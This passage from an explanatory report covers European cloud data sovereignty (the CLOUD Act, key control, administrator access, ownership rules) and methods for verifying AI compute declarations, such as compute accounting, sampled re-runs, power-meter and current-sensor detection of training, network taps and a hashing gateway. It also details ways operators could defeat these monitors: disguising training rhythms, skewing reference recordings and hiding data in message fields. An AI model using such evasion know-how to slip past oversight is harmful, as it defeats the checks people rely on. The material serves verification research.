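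The ledger would constrain Microsoft itself only if someone outside the company held the ledger's roots. Even then, it would cover only engineers' access to European systems. It would not cover a backup job that copies a mailbox to another continent, because no engineer has to log in for that job to run.

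## Territorial control: keys, staff and legal orders

Even if a provider could prove that every copy of a customer's data was in one building in Paris, the customer wouldn't know whether an American court could order the provider to hand the data over. That depends on who can use the encryption keys, who can administer the machines, and which governments can give orders to the company behind them.

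### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant didn't cover data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data that US providers control abroad.

The new rule, section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires a provider to preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States". The duty therefore depends on whether the provider can get the data. An American provider that can retrieve a file stored in Paris has to produce it as if it were stored in Virginia.

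Under the section, investigators still need the legal instrument that the rest of the chapter requires, which for the contents of recent messages is a warrant from a judge. Intelligence agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Richard (2025) explains in *Rapport n° 199*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, that section 702 lets these agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers outside the United States.

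A provider can ask the court to cancel a CLOUD Act order, but the conditions are narrow. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the provider must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner living outside the United States and that disclosure risks breaking another country's law. That country must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. The UK has one, but France doesn't appear to. A provider without this option can still invoke comity, the courts' practice of respecting other countries' laws, but the judge may rule against it.

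Providers reply that Europe claims similar powers. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the EU's e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is. This is a fair reply to the claim that the American rule is unique, but it doesn't help a French hospital that wants to keep its records out of reach of American orders.

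### What Microsoft told French legislators

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he answered, as quoted by PPC Land.

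According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux said Microsoft checks each request and can refuse one that is formally unfounded, but must comply with a valid one. Microsoft wants to tell the customer, but must first ask the US authorities for permission. He also said the situation had never arisen. According to PPC Land, he cited Microsoft's transparency reports, which showed no European company affected in recent years.

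De Bilbao gave a slightly different answer eleven months later, also under oath. She said that Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations, but had had one case involving a private company in the past three years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She gave no date or country for that case, so both witnesses may have been right: it could have come after June 2025 or involved a company outside Europe.

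At the same hearing, the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) whether they would have to hand over French data once they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said that Google obeys the courts in every country where it operates. Microsoft's representative said that the company contests such requests, and AWS's representative said that the question had never arisen. Chatelain took the lack of direct answers as a yes, and she was probably right, because an American company that has lost its last appeal has no lawful way to refuse, as Carniaux had already conceded.

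### Who can use the keys

Microsoft and AWS told the inquiry that they encrypt all the data they store. Encryption protects a customer against a court order only if the provider can't use the key. By default, AWS manages the keys, and Microsoft does the same for customers such as the Scottish police.

Some customers generate a key themselves and upload it to the provider's key service. They know that the key is strong, but the provider stores it on its own equipment and uses it in its own software, so a legal order could still make the provider hand over readable files.

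With external key management, the key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that the customer owns and that performs encryption without releasing the key. Baker Donelson's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* lists this among the features Microsoft has announced for European customers. Such systems typically work as follows:

1. The cloud service encrypts each file with its own data key.
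2. It sends the data key to the customer's module, which encrypts it with a master key and sends it back.
3. The service stores the encrypted data key next to the file and erases the readable one.
4. To open the file later, the service sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it and returns it.

If the customer switches the module off, the provider can't open a stored file unless it has kept that file's data key. The module also logs every request, so the customer has a record that the provider doesn't write. If the provider received a secret order for files that nobody had opened in years, it would have to request thousands of data keys from the customer's module, and the customer might notice.

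Files in daily use have much less protection. When an employee opens a document, the provider's machine receives the data key and decrypts the document in memory. The provider could copy the decrypted text at that moment, and the module's log would show one ordinary request.

A customer can test part of this arrangement by switching off the module and trying to open a file. If the file still opens after any temporarily stored keys have expired, someone else has a usable key. If it doesn't open, normal access depends on the module, but the provider may still have data keys it saved earlier.

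Homomorphic encryption would let the provider search or edit files without decrypting them, but it is slow, and AWS told the inquiry it had no widely available version. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft's technology director in France, pointed instead to confidential computing, which still requires trusting the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine.

Perhaps few customers use the strongest options. Limantour didn't know what share of Microsoft's customers held their own keys, and AWS's Julien Lépine didn't know how many ran their own security modules. A provider can truthfully advertise a service that prevents it from reading customers' data, even if it can still read the data of most of its customers.

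AWS's public affairs director, Arnaud David, made a broader argument to the inquiry. He said that the law can only require a company to produce data it can technically access, and that AWS's Nitro server hardware keeps its own staff out. The argument is good if the hardware works as described, but AWS designs that hardware and writes its software, so a government might order it to change them. The limits of that power are unclear. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken an iPhone's lock, then dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

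### Who can administer the system

An administrator may be able to copy data, change permissions or install new software, so the customer needs to know who the administrators are and whose instructions they follow. Neither is easy to learn from login records.

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers passed instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command. Microsoft defended the arrangement as consistent with government requirements, but said within days that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud.

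Many of the checks in use would have missed this, because both the data and the person at the keyboard were in the United States. A timing test would have shown that the servers were in the right place, and an audit of login locations might have shown only American ones. ProPublica learned how the work was done largely by interviewing people who knew the programme, and no measurement of the machines could have revealed it.

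Commercial customers face a more open version of the problem. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft's staff and contractors can reach Microsoft 365 data from more than 100 countries, about 70 of which had no European or UK finding that they protect police data adequately. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the UK government, told the outlet that Microsoft could confine data to one area with existing technology but doesn't.

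Providers now offer to let only staff in Europe access customer data. This should reduce the risk from a careless or coerced engineer elsewhere. It protects less against legal orders to the company, because managers in Seattle can still instruct an engineer in Dublin. A verifier also has to check that the engineer in Dublin isn't an escort who enters commands for engineers elsewhere.

Software updates give the provider another way into the system. To address this, S3NS, a French cloud company that runs Google's technology, has Google place each update on a quarantine server. Thales, the French defence company that controls S3NS, then decides whether and when to install it. Google told the inquiry that it can't see what happens after it hands over an update. Thales also has access to the source code.

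This protection depends on how well Thales can inspect what it receives. Updates arrive continuously, and a hidden flaw can be hard to find even with access to the code. Delaying updates to check them for foreign interference may also leave customers open to ordinary criminals. Chatelain said that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, put the average time before attackers exploit an unpatched flaw at five days, while other specialists had told her 24 hours.

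### Who owns the company

Ownership is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, because company registers and shareholder agreements exist outside the provider's systems. France has made ownership a criterion for SecNumCloud, the security qualification that ANSSI grants to cloud services. The provider must have its registered office in the EU. Companies based outside the EU may hold at most 24% of its capital or voting rights individually and 39% together.

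These limits exclude AWS, Google and Microsoft as direct providers, so Google and Microsoft supply technology to French companies instead. Google owns 5% of one of them, S3NS, and has a board observer with no vote or veto. ANSSI qualified S3NS's service for three years in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini founded Bleu to offer Microsoft's software. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu, which was still waiting for qualification in May 2026.

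The aim is to leave the American company without control of the data, so that an order to it produces no data. This seems the strongest legal protection available, but it has gaps. Section 2713 doesn't mention a provider's nationality, so a European company with substantial business in the United States might also receive an order. A legally independent provider can also still rely on a foreign supplier. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if updates stop. Limantour thought a system without updates would take half-years, not days, to become seriously risky.

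Services with the qualification also cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's other services, according to an estimate by France's Court of Auditors that Richard cites. Her committee was considering a bill to protect all public data in the cloud from foreign laws of this kind. It narrowed the bill to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed the start until 2030.

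A provider's owner can change after a customer has signed a contract. Solvinity, a Dutch company, hosts infrastructure for DigiD, the login that Dutch citizens use for tax, pension and medical services. When the American company Kyndryl tried to buy Solvinity, Dutch lawmakers worried about the CLOUD Act, and the government blocked the purchase on 25 May 2026, according to Jones Day (2026). The purchase would have given an American company control of the provider even if no servers moved. A customer can guard against this with a contract that lets it leave if the provider's owner changes, although moving a national login system could take years.

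### European disclosure rules and scores

Since 12 September 2025, Article 28 of the EU Data Act has required cloud providers to state on their websites which jurisdiction the infrastructure of each service falls under. They must also describe in general terms how they prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data when this would conflict with European law.

The duty concerns the infrastructure, so an American provider with servers in Frankfurt could probably name Germany and leave out its parent company. The second statement covers the company's measures but not the orders it has received. A published statement is still useful because a customer can compare it with the contract and hold the provider to it.

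The European Commission went further for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, assesses a service against eight objectives and gives each a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, companies outside the EU have full control. At level 4, the service is under complete EU control and has no critical dependency elsewhere. A buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bid that falls short. The remaining bids get a weighted score:

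| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic (ownership, investment and similar matters) | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

Under these weights, a provider with no marks for law and jurisdiction but full marks for everything else would score 90%. The minimum levels therefore matter more than the total to a customer worried about foreign orders. Buyers also depend heavily on what bidders submit, so the framework organises evidence about control but produces little that is new. S3NS has done well under the Commission's approach. Google told the French inquiry that the Commission had chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for the Commission's own sensitive needs.

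According to Baker Donelson, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and it still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that the Act would create four tiers of sovereignty requirements, and argued that American companies couldn't meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. The text can change a good deal before it becomes law, and American providers have a strong interest in changing it.

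### Testing the AWS European Sovereign Cloud

In January 2026 AWS opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, based in the German state of Brandenburg, and kept ownership of it instead of handing its technology to a European owner. AWS told the French inquiry that this cloud is physically and operationally separate from its others, and that the European staff who run it have a copy of all the source code. The cloud could therefore keep working if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before ending any service.

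According to AWS, auditors confirmed that its controls for European corporate structures, staff, data residency and separation were suitably designed and in place. These were Type 1 reports, so they don't show whether the controls worked over time. AWS wrote the sovereignty criteria itself, in its Sovereign Reference Framework. The reports covered 69 services, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*, while AWS told the inquiry in May that it offered more than 100.

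An AWS software engineer in the United States, whose post on the forum Hacker News was quoted by InfoQ (2026), reported being unable to see anything that happened in the European cloud, even in a service the engineer's own team develops. The engineer had to fix faults by passing messages to a colleague there, and problems that would normally take a day or two could take a month. Employees have some reason to praise their employer's products, so this complaint is more believable. The account also shows that Americans still write software that the European cloud runs.

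The Dutch government paid for a legal review by Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm with an Amsterdam office. The firm concluded that US access to customer data, or a suspension of service because of US sanctions, was unlikely but not inconceivable. Access would reach only metadata, such as file names, sizes and access times, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026). Metadata can still reveal sensitive information. If a prosecutor's office opens a folder named after a company every day for a month, someone who sees the metadata could guess that the company is under investigation.

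The firm didn't test AWS's technical or organisational measures, so its conclusion about metadata relies on those measures working as AWS describes. In April 2026 Dutch ministers told parliament that the cloud did not offer full sovereignty (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). They saw no reason to investigate further and were giving priority to European suppliers. When David cited the study to the French inquiry a few weeks later, he said it had found a break in service improbable. He left out "not inconceivable", but added that he wasn't saying a break could never happen.

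The claim about disconnection is the best suited to a practical test. Germany's BSI had not yet tested it at the launch, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. In October, Becker (2026), in *AWS*, reported that AWS would disconnect the Brandenburg cloud from AWS's backbone, the network that links its data centres, on Saturday 24 October. No independent account of the result seems to have appeared.

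A successful drill would be good evidence that the cloud can run for a while without the United States. Some dependencies would take longer to show up, such as a security certificate that expires after 90 days or a flaw that only an American team knows how to fix. AWS also has time to prepare for a drill that it schedules and runs. In a stricter version, BSI would choose the date, the link would stay closed for weeks and the European staff would be asked to repair a serious fault.

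Even that would show only whether the service could keep running, not whether the data would stay secret. An American court could still give AWS an order while the network link was cut, and the parent company could pass it on by telephone once the link was back. Whether the European company could refuse depends on German law and on whether a US judge thinks the parent controls the data.

Microsoft's Azure Local and a similar Google product avoid this problem by running on machines in the customer's own building, with no link to the provider. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) describes Microsoft's expansion of such options in October 2026. The customer can check the main claim, that the machines are disconnected, by inspecting the cables. But it has to run the machines itself, which is much of the work a cloud provider would normally do.

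### Secret orders

People can tell when a foreign order cuts off their service, but they may not notice an order to disclose their data. The United States has imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and Google's representative confirmed to the inquiry that Guillou could not open a Gmail account. A US court can forbid a provider to tell the customer about a disclosure order, and national security orders usually require secrecy.

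A hospital can't infer from its cloud provider's silence whether the provider has received a legal order, because it would also hear nothing if the order were secret. Better instruments wouldn't help. Copying a file for a court uses the same disks, keys and network links as copying it for a backup, and a measurement can't reveal why someone made the copy.

Providers respond by citing their transparency reports. David said no request, including secret ones, had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google publishes only ranges for FISA requests, such as 0 to 500, and its representative said the French staff did not know more precise figures.

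Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, didn't see how a company could publish an exact count when some of the orders were secret. He added that if the counts were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA would be useless. The second point is weak, because American authorities could use both laws constantly against private individuals and American companies without ever accessing a French ministry's files. The first point is stronger, but it applies less to a count of zero, because a company that has never disclosed such data has no secret to keep and can say so.

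A provider's statement that it has made no disclosures is worth something, but it has to come from someone who would know. A secret order might be known only to a few lawyers and engineers in the United States, so a French executive can truthfully swear that she knows of no disclosure while one is taking place. The oath discourages her from lying, but it doesn't give her access to her employer's secrets. It is also unclear what a company would do with its public statement after its first secret disclosure, since removing it would give customers a hint and keeping it would mean publishing something false.

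The providers' best argument is that such orders are rare. Computable reports that an earlier Greenberg Traurig study found that American authorities almost never use the CLOUD Act to get European customers' data, and that the Dutch cybersecurity centre endorsed the finding. If a provider had 100,000 European business customers and disclosed one customer's data every three years, the average customer's risk would be 1 in 300,000 a year. A business such as a furniture shop has far more to fear from criminals, and a large provider will probably protect it from them better than it could protect itself.

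Critics answer that governments don't pick their targets at random. The risk for a court that has indicted an American ally, or a company competing for a defence contract, could be thousands of times the average. Past orders are also a poor guide to next year's, since a new administration can change its priorities without changing the law. Studies of how often orders occur rely on what companies and governments are willing to reveal, so they are weakest on secret orders.

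Customers can best assess their exposure to legal orders by asking what data the provider would be able to hand over. If an archive is encrypted and its key has never left the customer's own hardware security module, the provider could produce only ciphertext and some metadata, whether or not the order is disclosed. It could produce the full contents of a mailbox that it continuously searches and filters.

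## How declarations of compute use can be checked

Outsiders also find it hard to check claims by AI developers and data-centre operators about how much computation their chips did and what it was for. A compute-use declaration states both, usually giving the amount as a number of operations (single additions or multiplications).

Most AI computation is either training or inference. In training, a program adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the use of the finished model.

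### What developers declare

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation the training took and give the figure to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The United States briefly had a similar rule. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). It also required reports on large computing clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

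Developers calculate the compute use they declare. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 200 billion weights trained on 14 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can check the multiplication, but both inputs come from the developer. The figure also covers only the model that the developer reported.

An international agreement would probably need fuller declarations, because rival states have more reason to distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The declaration of use would include model weights, code, training data and records of use. A government body or a third party could check the declarations. In nuclear arms control, the United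 States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many countries as a third party.

Baker and colleagues' proposal covers only computing work that occupies thousands of chips for months. No company would want to send its model weights to a rival state, so they propose that verifiers test them on machines that reveal only the result. A list of data centres is less sensitive, although an enemy could use it to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

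### Four tasks

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks:

1. Check that the operator did the declared work as stated.
2. Check that this work meets the rules. An operator might honestly declare a model that it had no permission to deploy.
3. Check that the known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Check that no large data centres or collections of chips exist beyond the declared ones.

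An operator that wants to cheat will choose the task where the verifier is weakest. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations in the first three tasks but only 20% in the fourth, the operator will build a hidden data centre, with an 80% chance of going undetected. It could also split a violation between tasks so that each part looks too small to matter. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for each task.

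The fourth task resembles checking exclusivity, but chips, unlike files, can't be copied. A verifier could trace a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, and check their locations in between. Tracing would be hardest for the millions of chips already sold. Intelligence agencies could look for the rest, and satellite images could help.

### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting addresses the third task. The verifier estimates how much computation the known chips performed and subtracts the declared work.

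Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Together they perform

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the operator declares only the training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 4 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained, roughly what 3,600 of the chips could do in a month. After three months at this rate, the unexplained operations would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold.

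The explanation may be innocent. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. At most, this raises the count from six to eight operations per weight and token. At eight, the declared run would need 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the chips performed. The verifier therefore has to read the training code to learn how much work the program repeats.

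Uncertainty about utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a program achieves, can also hide the gap. The example assumes that Nvidia's H100 chips run at 40% of their published maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At 33%, the chips would have performed 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and nothing would be missing. At 45%, about 6 × 10²⁴ would be missing. A verifier who knows only that utilisation was between 33% and 45% can't tell whether the operator hid anything.

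The operator can exploit this by blaming slow software. To test that excuse, the verifier can run part of the declared program on similar chips and time it. If the program reaches 40% utilisation there, the declared training should have taken under 25 days, and the operator has to explain what the chips did for the other five. They may have been idle, or the operator may have repeated a failed run, but it should have records of either.

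Watching for longer doesn't remove a consistent error in the utilisation estimate. In the example, a 5% error amounts to about 10²⁴ operations a month, which adds up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ over a year. The same percentage error also matters more in larger data centres. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, 5% is 1,000 chips, but in one with 200,000 it is 10,000, enough for a large secret project.

### Re-running a sample

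A verifier can check that declared work happened by repeating some of it. For training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes commitments to them, to the code and to the order of the data. The verifier picks an interval at random, starts from the saved weights and repeats the training up to the next saved copy. If the declaration is true, the resulting weights should match that copy.

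This requires the operator's most valuable files, so Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters". The verifier would supply, secure and run the computers, while the operator would control everything that leaves the building. A typical output might be just "pass" or "fail". The same cluster could do the second task, testing whether declared models meet the rules. Nobody appears to have built such a cluster for rival states. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator may be able to construct false training records that still match when part of the training is repeated, so the verifier would need further tests of the code and data.

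Honest results can also differ slightly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together.

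A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and then the rest of it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different answers. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that processing requests in batches changed the chosen token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models.

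One solution is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues repeat inference with the same random numbers that the operator used to choose among likely tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the size of the remaining mismatches shows whether something is wrong. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a compressed version with 4-bit weights. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, especially when the operator and the verifier used different chips.

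Any tolerance gives a dishonest operator room to hide something, so exact repetition would be better. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that common inference software gives identical results if the verifier knows five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

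The main exception was software that lets parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in some software for compressed models.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on a part of the model called an attention block, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. It covers only inference and only one family of model designs.

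Imitating a chip this way is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample of records. As with residency checks, a few thousand random records are usually enough to reveal a recurring fault. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests to a large model takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for a day of requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid repeating requests, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needed about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

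Operators can also use software that gives the same result at any batch size, but it reduces throughput. Cankaya puts the loss for an early version at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for the first implementation and 34% for a later one. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek says its own version reduces throughput very little.

A verifier might prefer software in which the batch size affects the result, because any requests an operator secretly adds to a declared batch may then change the rounding and be detected. But this clue is unreliable. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and that the batch size often made no difference for long prompts.

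Exact records also have to be very thorough. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more items than Cankaya, including data stored from earlier requests and the order in which requests arrived. According to the paper, even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match. A verifier therefore needs a rule for honest mismatches, or operators will use them to excuse dishonest ones.

Exact repetition of training is less advanced. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), researchers repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every result matched exactly. Their audit raised no false alarms in 15,000 checks of honest records. They also showed why the sealed record must be complete. If it left out the identity of the original model, for instance, a company could secretly start from a different one. These models are small,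 and the largest training runs spread their work over thousands of chips, so there are many more places where the order of additions can change.

Even when a rerun of the declared computation matches exactly, it shows only that the declared inputs lead to the declared result. The operator may have used other chips for undeclared work, so the verifier still has to account for those chips.

### How much work a power meter can miss

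Chips use electricity for every operation, so a verifier can check declared compute use against readings from its own meter on the power cable. These readings, unlike utilisation figures from the operator's software, don't pass through any machine the operator controls.

Checking declared compute against energy use is difficult because operations differ in how much energy they use. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy than multiplying varied numbers because it switches fewer transistors. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that declared work with 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The hidden work that used the least energy per operation, with 8-bit numbers, took about 0.51 picojoules.

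The meter shows only the total. A fair verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so it must allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation. A cheating operator can use data that needs only 1.10 and spend the difference on hidden work. With energy in picojoules, the limit is

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + spare energy] / 0.51.

The spare energy comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power, which varied by about 41 watts. A provider can thus hide about two operations for each one it declares, as long as the chip has time for them. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the remaining 58% of the time it can do hidden 8-bit work equal to 116% of its 16-bit capacity.

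The researchers don't know whether an operator could achieve all the worst conditions at once. But when they ran honest and dishonest programs that used the same total energy, the dishonest ones did hidden work equal to as much as 41% of capacity. The most hidden work that a verifier with only a power meter and the declared number format could miss is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity.

More information lowers the upper limit considerably:

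| What the verifier knows or assumes, with each row adding to the one above | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from re-running it | 34% |
| That hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic samples of language-model computation | 7.1% |
| That the chip was active throughout | 5.9% |

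The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing it is ready for use, and that without one the limit stays near 100%. An antenna beside the rack might eventually detect the clock speed.

Even 5.9% is a lot of computation in a large data centre. If it applied to the 20,000 chips in the accounting example, each with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the operator could hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. That is close to the amount the verifier was trying to explain. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the tests covered individual A100 chips and did not establish a limit for a whole facility.

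### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings are more useful for recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. Training alternates between phases that use different amounts of power, such as calculating on a batch of data and updating the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program to distinguish between training, inference and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but recorded only permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre. Their program searches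 for the rhythm of large training runs, which repeat their phases about once a second, and tracks that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 23.4 hours of recordings | Simulated power readings |
| Detection | 97% of recordings put in the right category | At least 99.9% of 5-second periods with forbidden training flagged | At least 96% of 5-minute periods with undisguised training detected |
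| False alarms | Part of the 3% put in the wrong category | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1% of periods without a main training run |
| Most effective disguise | Cut detection to between 48% and 88%, until a second test raised it to at least 98% | None of the five tested worked | Hid up to 73% of periods |

The disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's program mixes inference with a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights. Kimpson didn't test that disguise, so his perfect record against the others is less reassuring than it looks.

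The disguise that hid 73% of five-minute periods in the simulation varies how much work the training program does between updates. But training usually lasts much longer than five minutes, and over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with false alarms in about 0.1% of honest ones. The disguise also makes training less efficient. In small experiments, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. Hiding the rhythm would therefore leave a larger gap that compute accounting could reveal.

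Kimpson's method can be weakened in a way that a verifier might not notice, because it sets its alarm level from permitted work recorded on chips that the operator controls. When he added 18 short periods of training to the 340 periods used to set that level, the program began to miss the disguised run that was hardest to detect. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, and ordinary training still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time, so a simple test would have suggested that the program worked. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and then test the program with well-disguised training.

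The opposite mistake, leaving permitted activity out of the reference recordings, is easier to spot because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip at rest, the program raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle. Recordings also don't transfer well between days. In a small test, the program used a reference from one day and flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

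An alarm in Kimpson's method means only that the chip did undeclared work, which could be a physics simulation. The data-centre method can mistake other work with a regular rhythm for training. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, and the data-centre figures come from a simulation, so neither result shows how well the methods would work in a real facility with thousands of chips.

### Taps on the links between chips

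Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. A network tap copies some of this traffic, and the verifier compares it with what the declared program should have sent. If the operator declared inference but the chips regularly exchanged the updates typical of training, the difference should be obvious.

The best taps would capture every message between chips, but according to Baker and colleagues, that would require redesigning the hardware that carries the messages, which is often proprietary and sometimes in the same package as the chip. Taps between server racks would be easier to install but would miss everything inside a rack. If the chips encrypt their messages, the operator also has to share the keys. Baker and colleagues list analyzing the traffic as an open problem, since nobody has a complete method for proving from it that a cluster ran only the declared program.

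Power sensors and taps need safeguards because the operator could tamper with them and the verifier could use them to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, take random devices apart and inspect their seals. Precise results might require a separate device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

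Staff can reveal things that no instrument measures, as when they told ProPublica about Microsoft's "digital escorts". They are also the easiest source to start using, because whistleblower programmes don't need new technology.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read parts of their employer's declarations, since an engineer can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. Employees could also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. The verifier could offer employees anonymity and rewards. It could also interview several people about the same project and look for contradictions.

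The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. An operator can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them a cover story. A large training run needs many engineers today, but may need fewer as AI takes over more of their work.

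### The hashing gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes routing all traffic in and out of a data centre through a gateway at its edge. The gateway would compute hashes of the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the contents. The verifier would later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching records to a private checking facility.

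The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that the result produces the same hash. If the operator used its chips to prepare secret results and sent them out among ordinary answers, it would have no honest computation to declare that reproduces that traffic. The verifier learns whether the record passed but doesn't see its contents.

An operator could also try to smuggle data out by encoding it in technical fields that the sender of an internet message can fill in freely, or in the gaps between messages. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Some fields need unpredictable values, and whoever chose those values could hide data in them. To prevent this, each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two.

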